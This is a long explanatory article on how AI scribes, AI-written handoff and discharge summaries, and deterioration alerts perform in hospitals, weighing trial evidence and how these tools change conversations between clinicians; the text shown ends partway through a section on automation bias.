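In a US Veterans Health Administration study, 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians, including doctors, pharmacists and nurse care managers, wrote notes from audio recordings of five standardised primary care visits, according to UW Medicine. Thirty raters, who didn't know which notes came from AI, scored the AI notes lower on all ten aspects of quality. For a patient with acute back pain, the clinicians' notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. For chest pain, the scores were 42.2 and 34.8, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Federal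 Practitioner reports that the gaps were wider for recordings with background noise or a speaker in a mask.

The clinicians in that study weren't running a clinic while they wrote, so their notes were probably better than those they write on a working day. The study also compared finished human notes with unedited AI drafts. Nurses and other colleagues read the edited notes in the patient's record, so the error rates above don't reliably show how many errors reach them. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that no research had yet examined the edited notes.

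### What the trials found

Three large studies have looked at what clinicians gain from AI scribes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) is a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which one third of the doctors used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, one third used Nabla, and the rest worked as usual. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a stepped-wedge trial at the University of Wisconsin. In this design, everyone eventually gets the tool, but in random order, so those still waiting serve as the comparison. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) compared clinicians who received a scribe with colleagues who didn't, without randomising anyone.

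| | UCLA | Wisconsin | Five American academic health systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 238 doctors | 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 8,581, of whom 1,809 received a scribe |
| Period | 2 months | 24 weeks | Rollouts between June 2023 and August 2025 |
| How much they used it | 33.5% of visits (DAX), 29.5% (Nabla) | Median 71% | Varied widely |
| Time on notes | 9.5% less with Nabla; no clear change with DAX | About 20 minutes less per 8-hour day | 16 minutes less per 8 hours of scheduled appointments |

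The savings are real but small. For a doctor who sees sixteen patients in eight hours, saving 16 minutes means saving one minute per patient. At the five health systems, total time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes, slightly less than the fall in time on notes, so some of the saving may have gone into other work on the computer. Time in the record outside working hours didn't change significantly. At Wisconsin, the reduction in after-hours work was no longer significant once the researchers removed the most extreme measurements.

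Low use probably explains some of the weak result at UCLA, where doctors used their scribes in about a third of visits, which dilutes any effect on their notes overall. In the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits spent 27 minutes less on notes. But they chose to use it that much, so they may be the people it suits best. At four of the five health systems, clinicians had also opted in to begin with.

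Scribes seem to improve clinicians' wellbeing more than they save time. At UCLA, stress and workload scores improved with both products, including DAX, which saved hardly any time. At Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment also rose, though not significantly, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Clinicians knew whether they had a scribe, and those who had wanted one may have reported feeling better for a while because they got it. Still, two randomised trials at different hospitals found improvements of the same kind.

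Afshar and Baumann also report high scores for note quality across 7,966 sampled notes, such as 4.57 for thoroughness on a scale that appears to run to 5. Their team's trial materials describe a language model doing the scoring. Because such a model works only from text, it would have no way to detect that a note lacks something nobody said aloud.

The trials mainly measured clinicians' time and well-being. None tested whether the next person to read the note was better informed, which matters more to a care team. In the five-system study, clinicians saw about one extra patient every two weeks. This helps patients waiting for an appointment, but it also means that some of the time a hospital might have expected clinicians to spend checking notes or talking to colleagues went to extra visits instead.

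### Speaking to the patient and the scribe

Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-system study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time saved was unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout. She called for work on how the tools change clinicians' approach to care. The Toronto study is about the conversation itself. The researchers watched five of the doctors at work, had the other twelve walk them through a typical visit, and interviewed all 17 in the autumn of 2024.

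The doctors liked not having to type. Ten of the 17 said they could listen more actively, and one described it as doing one mental task at a time after years of doing two or six. Eleven let patients move freely between problems because the AI scribe would sort the topics afterwards.

The doctors also began to speak differently. When a patient said that it hurt "here", one doctor would say aloud that this was the medial left knee, so that the scribe would record the location. Others described each step of an examination aloud, or ended the visit with a spoken summary. Ten of the doctors thought patients understood more as a result, which is plausible, since patients now hear findings that their doctors used to leave unsaid. This is one of the clearer side benefits of a clinical AI tool.

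Speaking to both the patient and the scribe also has drawbacks. A good note records what the doctor looked for and didn't find, because the absence of a sign can rule out a disease, but reciting a list of absent signs to a patient is awkward. And doctors don't want to say everything they suspect. One felt a lump and told the patient it needed further investigation. She later added to the note that the mass was large and fixed to the chest wall, which she would never have said in the room. Another waited until a patient had left, then typed an instruction for the scribe to add that the patient had significant health anxiety.

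Doctors who typed their own notes could silently record a suspicion as it occurred to them. With an AI scribe, they have to remember to add it afterwards, perhaps at the end of the day. These suspicions are often what the next clinician most needs to know. One doctor used to look at the length of her note during the visit and, if it seemed short, ask herself which questions she had forgotten. She lost that prompt when she began using the scribe. Five of the doctors found it harder to recall patients whose notes they hadn't written.

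Patients may change what they say, too. Seven doctors suspected that some patients held back, and one patient asked his doctor not to record a sensitive problem even after the doctor offered to delete it. Some doctors didn't mention the scribe in visits they expected to be distressing. That's considerate, but it means notes on these visits are produced differently from the rest, and Huang and colleagues suggest marking each note to show whether a scribe helped write it.

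All of this comes from doctors who volunteered, most of whom were satisfied with their scribes, and the researchers interviewed no patients. Evidence from patients is thinner and mixed. At Wisconsin, researchers invited 856 patients to interviews, and the 20 who took part described clinicians as more attentive and their explanations as clearer. Harvey (2026) found no significant change in patient survey scores for "provider listened to me" when clinicians used a scribe. Doctors may overestimate how much better they listen, or the scores may already have been high, with little room to rise.

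The researchers expect transcription errors to matter less as products improve, but they think the limits of recording only sound are more likely to last. If so, doctors will keep choosing between talking naturally, which produces a poorer note, and saying things aloud so that the recording captures them.

### What hospital staff expect

A hospital ward is a harder setting for an AI scribe than a family doctor's office because more people are talking, and more of them to one another. Nobody in the two studies here had used a scribe with real inpatients, so the findings describe only expectations.

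For *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* (2026), Jalilian, Manafi and colleagues interviewed 52 doctors, nurses, respiratory therapists and other staff in UCLA's intensive care units after showing them the AI scribe Nabla at work. Several expected people to talk differently on rounds. One senior doctor predicted more formal medical language and fewer flippant remarks. A nurse thought people would choose their words more carefully, and a respiratory therapist worried they would describe cases less frankly.

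On balance the staff expected this to improve communication, and it might help teaching, since trainees would hear more of the reasoning. But the loss of frankness could do harm. On an intensive care round, clinicians often need to say that they don't understand what is wrong with a patient, or that yesterday's plan was a mistake. They may hesitate to say so if they think it will go in the permanent record, and a confident, formal note wouldn't show that anyone had held back.

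The same staff saw a gap that a scribe could fill. One trainee said that handoffs currently leave no written trace. A nurse said that the record sometimes doesn't explain why a patient went from full resuscitation to a do-not-resuscitate order, and that a scribe could capture the family discussion behind the change. Another trainee thought that if a scribe had to produce a note from the checklist for patients arriving from the operating room, people would actually have to use the checklist. One senior doctor asked whether handoffs would take longer if somebody then had to verify the note.

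Few of the intensive care staff worried that colleagues would fail to edit the drafts. But in the Davis pilot, about one note in seven went through unchanged, which is a reason to be less sure that clinicians will edit them.

The junior doctors in Ireland had tried a scribe in simulated rounds. One proposed that a single first-year doctor could check and print all the notes, freeing the others to see patients who had been unwell overnight. This could save time, but rounds there sometimes split between the orthopaedic ward and patients in other parts of the hospital, so the doctor checking a note might not have been at the bedside. They could spot a misspelt drug, but would have little chance of noticing that the note left out a scan the consultant had asked for.

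Another doctor, who had a hearing impairment, described the scribe as another set of ears, a benefit the researchers hadn't been looking for. The group also expected practical problems. The hospital still uses paper charts, so someone would have to print and file each note, and a slow internet connection would slow down the round.

### What a handoff does besides passing on facts

A written summary can carry most of the facts in a handoff, but even a good one can't fully replace it, as the invented patient with pneumonia shows. Suppose the day nurse tells the night nurse the patient's temperature, her oxygen level and when her next antibiotic is due. All of that is already in the record.

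Then the night nurse asks whether the patient has been out of bed. The day nurse realises that the patient hasn't since lunch, and has been quieter than usual. Nobody had written this down because nobody had noticed it until the night nurse asked, so a summary of the record could not have included it, however accurate the software was.

Clinicians also use handoffs to convey doubt. A day nurse may say that the numbers are fine but that she is still worried about the patient. Her concern is vague and hard to enter in a form, but it prompts her colleague to check on the patient early and often. Tone of voice and hesitation convey some of this doubt, and they are lost in text.

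The two nurses also agree on who will do what. For example, a blood test result is due at nine, and the night nurse says she'll check it and call the doctor if it's bad, so it becomes her job. A document can list "check blood result" as a task, but that doesn't mean anyone has agreed to do it. If the night nurse never opens the document, each nurse may believe that the other is dealing with it. Doctors using order entry also wrongly assumed that someone else was dealing with a task.

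I-PASS, the best-known attempt to improve handoffs, includes some of this. American and Canadian paediatricians developed the programme for junior doctors, and its name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver. Contingency planning means saying what might go wrong overnight and what to do about it. In the synthesis, the person taking over repeats the main points, asks questions and restates what they have to do.

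Amy Starmer and colleagues reported on I-PASS in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014, using data from 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

Like the order-entry studies of children's deaths, this study only compared hospitals with their own past. The programme also combined several measures (workshops, role play, feedback from seniors who watched junior doctors hand over, and a structured written document), so the results can't show how much the conversation contributed. They are fair evidence that a structured document and a structured conversation, used together, make care safer. They don't support keeping the document and dropping the conversation, which a hospital short of time might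 do with an AI summary.

### AI-written handoffs and discharge summaries

Current software could plausibly draft the patient summary and the action list in I-PASS, since both come largely from the record. In an early test, Vince Hartman and colleagues (2024) used a language model and records from 1,600 emergency visits to write the notes that emergency doctors write when they admit a patient to a ward, and compared them with the doctors' own. The AI notes scored higher on automatic measures of how closely a note matched the record. But emergency doctors who reviewed a sample rated the human notes higher, by 4.36 to 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.50 to 4.06 for safety.

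That result is two years old, and today's models are much stronger, so the size of the gap is mostly of historical interest. The disagreement between the two kinds of measure is more useful. A good handoff note leaves out most of the record and stresses the one thing that worries the doctor, which lowers its score on a measure of overlap with the record. The reviewers also only read the notes, and nobody on a ward relied on an AI note to take over a patient and care for them overnight.

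In Stanford's 2026 pilot of AI-written discharge summaries, reviewers found omissions in 25% of the summaries they examined and rated 88% as having no potential for harm. The two figures are compatible because a discharge summary deliberately leaves out most of a hospital stay, and clinicians disagree about what belongs in it. But a reviewer at the hospital has to guess what the patient's own doctor will need three weeks later. A missing line about a drug that the team stopped may look minor to someone who already knows why they stopped it.

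An AI summary also displaces the least communication at discharge. The general practitioner usually doesn't speak with the hospital team, and one of the Irish junior doctors said there was always a backlog of summaries. A decent draft on the day of discharge would be clearly better than a good summary that arrives after the patient's first appointment.

Shift changes are different because a conversation does take place. National Nurses United, an American nurses' union, surveyed nurses about AI and found that those whose hospitals automated handoffs often disagreed with the results. The union is a prominent critic of AI in nursing, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The survey can't show who was right when a nurse and a report disagreed, but it does show that nurses were forming their own view of the patient and comparing it with the software's, which hospitals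 should want to continue. It would be useful to know whether the nurses corrected the report, told the colleague taking over, or did neither.

Research on AI for nurse handovers is far behind its use in hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence in Nurse Handover* (Singh, Ahmed and Nashwan, 2026) describes most applications as conceptual or at the pilot stage, without robust experimental evidence, and finds little proof so far that they reduce errors or shorten handovers. A third of the American hospitals in the 2025 national survey already reported using AI to summarise records for nursing handoffs.

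Singh and colleagues recommend that hospitals pilot such tools and track handover time, completeness of documentation, errors and user satisfaction. These measures are sensible, but a tool could do well on the first two while nurses stopped asking one another questions. To detect this, someone would need to sit in on handovers before and after the tool is introduced and count the questions.

### Fewer omissions and one conversation less

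A better summary can leave patients no safer. In an invented example, a hospital produces 1,000 handoff summaries, and 20% of them leave out something important. The clinician handing over reviews each summary and catches half of the omissions. That clinician then talks with the one taking over, and together they catch half of the rest.

A hospital might buy a tool that halves the number of omissions in its summaries. Staff might then read the summaries instead of talking to each other, because the summaries are so much better.

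| | Before the tool | With the tool, conversation dropped | With the tool, conversation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an omission | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Still there after the author's review | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Still there after the conversation | 50 | 50 (nobody talked) | 25 |

In both of the first two columns, 5% of summaries reach the next clinician with something important missing. An evaluation of the summaries alone would correctly report that the tool had halved the omissions. Finding that patients were no better off would require checking how many omissions reached the clinician taking over.

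If a share *p* of summaries has an omission, the author catches a share *r* of these, and clinicians catch a share *c* of the rest in conversation, then the share that gets through is *p* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *c*). Dropping the conversation removes the last factor, so the tool has to cut omissions by at least *c* to make up for it. If clinicians catch only 10% of the remaining omissions in conversation, a 10% reduction would be enough, but if they catch 80%, the tool would have to remove four omissions out of five.

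No study in this section measured *c*, and a hospital that drops the conversation can no longer measure it. The calculation also assumes that the author's review stays as good as before. If the author reads faster because the drafts are usually fine, and catches 30% of omissions instead of half, then 7% get through without a conversation, which is worse than before the hospital bought the tool. With the conversation, 3.5% get through.

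The invented figures favour the conversation by treating the two checks as independent. If the author does most of the talking, he may forget the same thing twice, and the conversation will catch less than half of the omissions. But the figures also understate the conversation's value, because they count only things that were known and should have been in the summary. They wouldn't include the fact that the patient hadn't been out of bed since lunch, because nobody knew that until the night nurse asked.

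## Alerts that change who talks to whom

A deterioration alert depends on conversation between colleagues, whereas an AI summary can make that conversation look unnecessary. A risk score helps only if someone acts on it, and on a ward that usually takes at least two people. When a hospital decides who receives the alert, it also decides who talks to whom, who has to speak first, and how much still depends on a nurse's own decision to call for help.

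### One alert, from score to bedside

Suppose the invented patient with pneumonia is in a hospital that uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a model that comes with the Epic record system. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how the index uses a standard statistical formula, an ordinal logistic regression, to weight 31 items from the record and combine them into a score from 0 to 100. The score estimates the patient's risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or death.

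At 3.05 on Tuesday afternoon the nurse enters a breathing rate of 26, up from 20 that morning. At 3.15 the software recalculates the patient's score, which rises from 52 to 66. (These numbers are invented too.)

At Stanford Hospital, when a patient's score reaches 65, the nurse and doctor get an alert at the same time. It prompts them to hold a huddle, a short structured meeting with a checklist of possible reasons for the decline. They should consider preventive steps but don't have to take any. Stanford chose 65 after testing how well the model predicted deterioration 6 to 18 hours ahead in 6,232 earlier patients. At that score, one in five flagged patients got worse in that window, and the model flagged only one in five of all the patients who did.

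RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, uses the same model but sets the threshold at 60. The alert skips the nurse and the doctor and goes by text message to the rapid response team, along with the main reason for the alert, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*.

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina took a third approach with Sepsis Watch. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes how a rapid response nurse in another part of the hospital monitors every emergency department patient on a tablet. Coloured cards show each patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours. When a card turns red, the nurse reads the patient's record and phones the senior emergency doctor.

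| | Stanford | Duke (Sepsis Watch) | RWJBarnabas |
|---|---|---|---|
| New score | Every 15 minutes | Every hour | Every 15 minutes |
| Trigger | 65 out of 100 | High risk, or sepsis criteria already met | 60 out of 100 |
| Who gets the alert | The patient's nurse and doctor | A remote rapid response nurse | The rapid response team |
| Next step | Joint huddle with a checklist | Record review, then a call to the senior doctor | Assessment by the team |

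### Asking a doctor before calling the team

Rapid response teams exist partly so that a worried nurse can get critical care help without working up through the ranks of doctors. Many nurses still ask a doctor first. In a survey that Daryl Jones and colleagues published in 2006, 72% of nurses at an Australian teaching hospital said they would call the covering doctor before the team, although the protocol let them call the team directly. The survey is old and covers only one hospital. Calling the doctor first is often sensible, because the doctor may be able to fix the problem in five minutes, but it adds a step that takes longest when the doctor is busy or unsure.

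RWJBarnabas sends alerts to the team instead of the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor. According to Becker's, its leaders chose this to keep administrative work down and avoid delays. Nobody on the ward has to decide whether the patient is ill enough to call the team, or risk annoying a senior colleague by being wrong. But the team can arrive at the bedside of a patient whose nurse didn't ask for it, and the ward doctor may hear about the problem from the team. Some staff will welcome the help, and others will take it as criticism of their work.

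At Stanford, the nurse and doctor still deal with the problem themselves, but an alert sent to both their phones gives the nurse a reason to call. Without it, a nurse with a hunch has to justify interrupting the doctor. In *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration* (Armitage, 2024), Ron Li, the senior doctor on the Stanford study, said the team wanted nurses to feel empowered to start conversations with doctors about changing a patient's care. He described the alert's effect as "basically a conversation that otherwise may not have happened".

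At Yale New Haven Hospital, a team of critical care nurses receives the alerts by phone, reads the record, sees the patient if necessary and works with the ward nurses. They call themselves "a second pair of eyes", according to *Examining the Role of AI in Changing the Role of Nurses*. Ward nurses may accept help more easily from a fellow nurse than from a doctor's team, though the review doesn't test this.

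A hospital can also show the score to everyone without prescribing a response. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a year of this at a Korean university hospital, where the score appeared beside the vital signs in the record. Rapid response staff, who worked only on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., reviewed the flagged patients and advised the ward. Only 1,409 of the 2,906 flagged patients (48%) had a reassessment or extra treatment within 24 hours. About 2% of the remaining flagged patients went on to have a cardiac arrest on the ward, so ignoring the alert was often harmless.

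The cardiac arrest rate was 1.06% among patients whose alerts staff acted on, roughly half the rate among those whose alerts they did not. But the comparison is biased in the alert's favour, because staff behaviour determined which group each patient was in. A patient whose heart stopped before anyone responded may well have been counted in the no-response group. Some co-authors also worked for VUNO, which makes the software. The trial is stronger evidence that staff leave some alerts unanswered when responding is optional than that responding halves cardiac arrests.

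### The Stanford huddle

Stanford switched the alert on in four general medical wards, one after another, between January and October 2021. Gallo and colleagues measured its effect with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below an arbitrary cut-off. A patient whose score peaked at 64 is about as ill as one whose score peaked at 66, but only the second patient's nurse and doctor got a message. Comparing all the patients who triggered the alert with all those who didn't would not have isolated its effect, because the alert picks out the sickest.

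They took each patient's highest score and counted how many patients had an escalation, meaning a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Then they fitted one straight line to the escalation rates of patients scoring within seven points below 65, and another to those within seven points above it, giving most weight to the patients nearest the cut-off. The estimated effect is the gap between the two lines where they meet the threshold:

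effect = (escalation rate approaching 65 from above) − (escalation rate approaching 65 from below)

Of the 9,938 patients admitted to the wards up to November 2022, 963 had scores in that range. The gap was −10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −20.1 to −0.8), so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to very large.

| Outcome | Estimated change at the threshold (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
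|---|---|---|
| Any escalation | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

Only the combined result is statistically significant. The interval for deaths includes both a considerable benefit and a considerable harm, so the study doesn't establish whether the huddle saved lives.

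The design otherwise holds up well. Patients on either side of the 65-point cut-off were similar in age and other illnesses, and their scores did not cluster on one side, as they might if someone had manipulated them. Before the alert went live, the same wards showed no significant jump at 65 (2.7 points, from −3.7 to 9.1). The main weakness is that the result depends on the range of scores included. When the researchers included patients more than nine points from the threshold, the estimate still favoured the alert but the interval included zero. The result also applies only to patients scoring near 65, whose danger may not be obvious, whereas doctors are probably already worried about a patient scoring 85.

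Gallo and colleagues evaluated the model, the message and the huddle as a package, and they say they can't tell which part helped. The model may have found patients whom the staff had missed. Or the staff may have needed only a prompt to talk, and a huddle at two o'clock every afternoon about the three frailest patients on the ward might have helped as much. A trial could test this by giving some wards the alert and others the daily huddle. The result would matter to a hospital with little money, because a huddle doesn't need software.

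The Stanford study's measure of success is also ambiguous. It counted rapid response calls as bad events, so fewer calls would register as an improvement. That could happen because the huddle prevented crises, but also because a nurse and doctor who had just agreed on a plan were slower to call the team when the plan failed. Comparing deaths would help distinguish the two, but the study had too few patients for that.

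### Automatic calls at eleven hospitals

In *NEJM AI* in July 2026, Thomas Nahass, an intensive care doctor at RWJBarnabas, and his colleagues reported on 23,132 high-risk patients at eleven of its New Jersey hospitals. According to a statement by RWJBarnabas Health (2026), hospital deaths among these patients fell from 23.1% before the alerts were introduced to 18.6% afterwards. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, an increase the hospitals had expected. The study also tracked transfers to intensive care as a balancing measure, an outcome used to check whether an improvement in one place causes harm in another, because many false alarms could have filled the intensive care beds. Transfers did not rise significantly.

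If the alerts caused even half of the fall in deaths, they would be worth having. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, writes that the study proved the alerts reduced deaths. But the study was a before-and-after comparison, like the order-entry studies of children's deaths, and other things changed at the same time.

While RWJBarnabas was introducing the alerts, it was also moving its hospitals to the Epic record system, which continued until October 2024. *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a news item from AONL, an American organisation of nurse leaders, adds that the group had also introduced a sepsis alert and begun reviewing patient deaths to learn from them. The sepsis alert or the reviews could have saved lives without the deterioration model. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness,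 alerts in the record and automatic calls to the team.

The patients may have changed too. The odds of dying fell by about 24% based on the raw death rates, but by 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk. So the later patients seem to have been less likely to die to begin with, and the adjustment can only account for recorded differences.

The group of patients counted as high-risk can also change. The study covers patients whose score passed the threshold, and the score depends on what nurses enter. Suppose that before the change 100 patients passed it and 23 died. After the training, nurses record breathing rates more often, so 20 milder cases also pass it, and one of them dies. The death rate drops from 23% to 20% although nobody's care has improved. Nothing in the statement suggests that this happened, but a hospital could check by looking at deaths among all its inpatients.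 In 2024, Becker's reported a 15% relative fall in inpatient deaths six months after the systemwide launch, based on the hospitals' own early data, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

Calls rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, or about 12 more for every 100 high-risk stays, and some of these presumably came from the alert. Even so, nurses' own calls could have fallen if they began waiting for the alert instead of ringing the team themselves. A log of who made each call would show whether that happened.

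Studies with a comparison group make it more plausible that alerts can save lives. Mount Sinai showed alerts on some units and suppressed them on others. Patients on the units that showed alerts were more likely to get drugs to support the heart and circulation, and less likely to die within 30 days, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives*.

The strongest evidence comes from a trial that randomized 74 hospital units. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died on units with the alert, against 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The alert's model uses nurses' documentation. Nurses tend to check on a patient more often, and write more, when something bothers them, so the score can reflect some of the unspoken worry that a written handoff loses. Doctors can then see the nurse's concern without the nurse having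 to argue for it.

The programmes that report benefits differ in what changed in the care. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, note that an earlier version of the eCART model was associated with more and earlier transfers to intensive care, and with fewer deaths. At Kaiser Permanente, where remote nurses reviewed the alerts, deaths fell without any demonstrated improvement in the process of care. Transfers did not rise significantly in New Jersey and probably fell at Stanford. These differences would be expected if an alert mostly makes people look at the patient earlier, since the right response then varies. They also make it hard to copy a successful programme.

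### The nurses who relayed the alerts at Duke

Duke had already tried automatic alerts based on a simpler score. Park and colleagues write that these produced too many alerts and didn't reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. With Sepsis Watch, Duke put a nurse between the software and the doctor.

Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight of these nurses and seven senior emergency doctors in early 2019, about four months after the launch. The hospital had trained the nurses thoroughly in the application and the steps to follow, while the doctors had heard about it in faculty meetings and by email. The plan specified that a nurse would phone a doctor, but it didn't address how it would feel for a nurse who had never seen the patient to call the senior doctor in charge and suggest that the doctor had missed something.

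Some of the first calls went badly. One nurse recalled doctors asking who she was and whether the call was about a lawsuit. They feared being sued if they declined treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, says doctors asked why the software had flagged a patient. She had no good answer, because the model outputs a risk with no explanation.

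The nurses worked out their own ways of making these calls. They avoided ringing just before a shift change, grouped several patients into one call, and asked whether it was a good time. They read the record before phoning so they could mention something specific, and one described ending with the question, "Are you thinking sepsis?" Asking this leaves the diagnosis to the doctor but still requires an answer. The nurses also said they didn't argue if a doctor disagreed. One pointed out that she was only looking at a screen, while the doctor knew the patient.

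Elish and Watkins (2020) studied the same programme in *Repairing Innovation* and call this repair work. A new tool disrupts existing social arrangements, and someone has to mend them before the tool can be effective. At Duke this fell mostly to the rapid response nurses, who managed the professional hierarchy and did emotional labour, such as choosing their words so that a doctor would listen. This is hidden work, meaning that the tool depends on it but no one planned, counted or paid for it. A hospital copying Sepsis Watch might buy the software and appoint a nurse to watch the tablet, but leave out the repair work that got doctors to pick up the phone.

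Neither account is fully independent. Sandhu's co-authors include people who built Sepsis Watch, and four of the 15 interviewees had helped to develop it. Elish had co-written a paper with the developers, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). These ties probably make the praise less reliable than the many complaints. The interviews also can't show whether the calls helped patients.

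The doctors preferred a phone call from a nurse to an automatic alert in the record. They admitted ignoring the alerts, while a call got their attention at once. One compared the nurse to an air traffic controller who collects information and passes it to the right people. But a call is also harder to ignore when it isn't useful. One doctor said that every call was "completely disruptive to workflow", and worse when it told him nothing new. Another had noticed that ordering blood cultures, a test for infection in the blood, seemed to bring a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. If he was right, the alert was based partly on his own suspicion of infection, which the nurse then relayed back to him.

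The nurses' distance from the department also caused problems. One said it would be hard to press a doctor to start antibiotics because "we don't work with them", and thought it would be different if she were there. The nurses also hesitated to call when there was little in the record, and often waited for more results. Because the model was already useful in a patient's first hour, the nurses who made its alerts acceptable sometimes also delayed them. They called only the senior doctor, who then had to find the junior doctor and the bedside nurse to pass the alert on, so the bedside nurse, who might have known most about the patient, heard last.

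Collaboration got easier over time, and Duke stopped requiring a call when the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or already begun treatment. Some doctors also thought about sepsis more because they expected a call. One imagined the Sepsis Watch staff upstairs looking down on him and thought that, on the whole, this helped his vigilance.

### False alarms and weak scores

Edelson and colleagues compared six early warning scores on the records of 362,926 stays at seven hospital sites in the Yale New Haven system. The two most relevant here are the Epic index that Stanford and New Jersey used and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a simple points system that a nurse can add up by hand. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set each score's high-risk threshold so that it flagged about the same proportion of stable patients.

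| | eCART (machine learning) | NEWS (by hand) | Epic index |
|---|---|---|---|
| High readings followed by intensive care or death within 24 hours | 23.3% | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| Deteriorating patients it flagged beforehand | 76.1% | 67.3% | 53.7% |
| Median warning time | 11 hours | 8 hours | 1 hour |

The Epic index did worse than NEWS, the points system, on every measure. It produced about six false alarms for each correct one, compared with four for NEWS and three for eCART. The warning times count a missed patient as zero hours, so the Epic index's one-hour figure partly reflects how many patients it missed. One of the affiliations on the paper is AgileMD, which markets eCART. That is a reason for caution about eCART's first place, but less of a reason to doubt that NEWS beat Epic.

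The two most encouraging results, at Stanford and in New Jersey, came from the Epic index, one of the weakest models in the comparison. Li thinks a model can help without being perfect if it is accurate enough to justify a conversation. The evidence fits that view, but accuracy still matters. With a better model, the same huddle or team would probably do more good, because it would waste fewer visits and see patients whom the Epic index misses.

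The routing also determines whose time a false alarm takes. At Stanford, each one occupies a nurse and a doctor. In New Jersey, it takes a critical care team away from other work. At Duke, the nurse screens out many of them by reading the record and deciding whether to call, which saves the doctors time but uses hers. Edelson and colleagues warn that staff will probably ignore a tool with many false alarms, or that it will draw nurses and intensive care beds away from patients who need them more. They also warn that a tool that misses patients may give staff a false sense of security.

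Alert fatigue depends heavily on the threshold. At Stanford, 771 patients reached the threshold of 65 in 22 months, roughly one a day across up to four wards, which seems bearable. At the lower threshold in the Yale comparison, the Epic index would have flagged a third of all patients. RWJBarnabas adjusted its system after finding it oversensitive. According to Pennic, the system also sends no message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response call or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

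There is little research on how staff experience these alerting systems. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* (Pan, Dowding and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of wearable and bedside monitors on ordinary wards. The studies covered 65,029 patients but only 323 clinicians, and fewer than half of them assessed user satisfaction. The problems reported included alarm fatigue and a poor fit with daily work.

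Rules against repeat alerts can be risky too. Duke now also has a general deterioration model that refreshes every 20 minutes. After one page about a patient, the system holds back further pages for six hours to limit alarm fatigue and let new data come in, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. Under that rule, an alert at 3.15 in the afternoon for the patient with pneumonia would block further pages until 9.15 in the evening, however high her score went. If the team saw her at 3.30 and left her on the ward, and she got worse at six, the only warning would come from her nurse, who would have to be as ready to call as before the hospital had the alert.

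## Deference to the tool

A nurse used to an alert may be less ready to call for help without one. If no alert comes, she may take that as a sign that the patient is fine, even while she watches the patient struggle for breath. This is automation bias, trusting the machine over other available evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, in which clinicians follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the software didn't prompt them, as in the nurse's case.

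Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means ignoring a tool's output when it is right. Staff at the Korean hospital who left cardiac arrest alerts unanswered may have been under-relying on the tool, or they may have sensibly ignored false alarms.

Hospitals often respond to worries about AI mistakes by pointing out that a clinician checks the output. The protection this gives depends on whether the clinician could have found the mistake alone and whether she still looks as carefully after seeing the tool's answer.

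### What a second reader adds

In an invented example, a program that marks abnormalities on scans misses 10% of them, and a clinician working alone misses 15%. If the clinician reads every scan as carefully as they would without the program, and also accepts all its correct marks, an abnormality goes undetected only when both miss it, which happens 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of the time.

Now suppose she relies on the program, studying the marked areas and only glancing at the rest. She then catches only 40% of what the program missed, instead of 85%. The share that both miss rises to 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%, which is four times what the hospital expected but still much better than the 15% she would miss alone.

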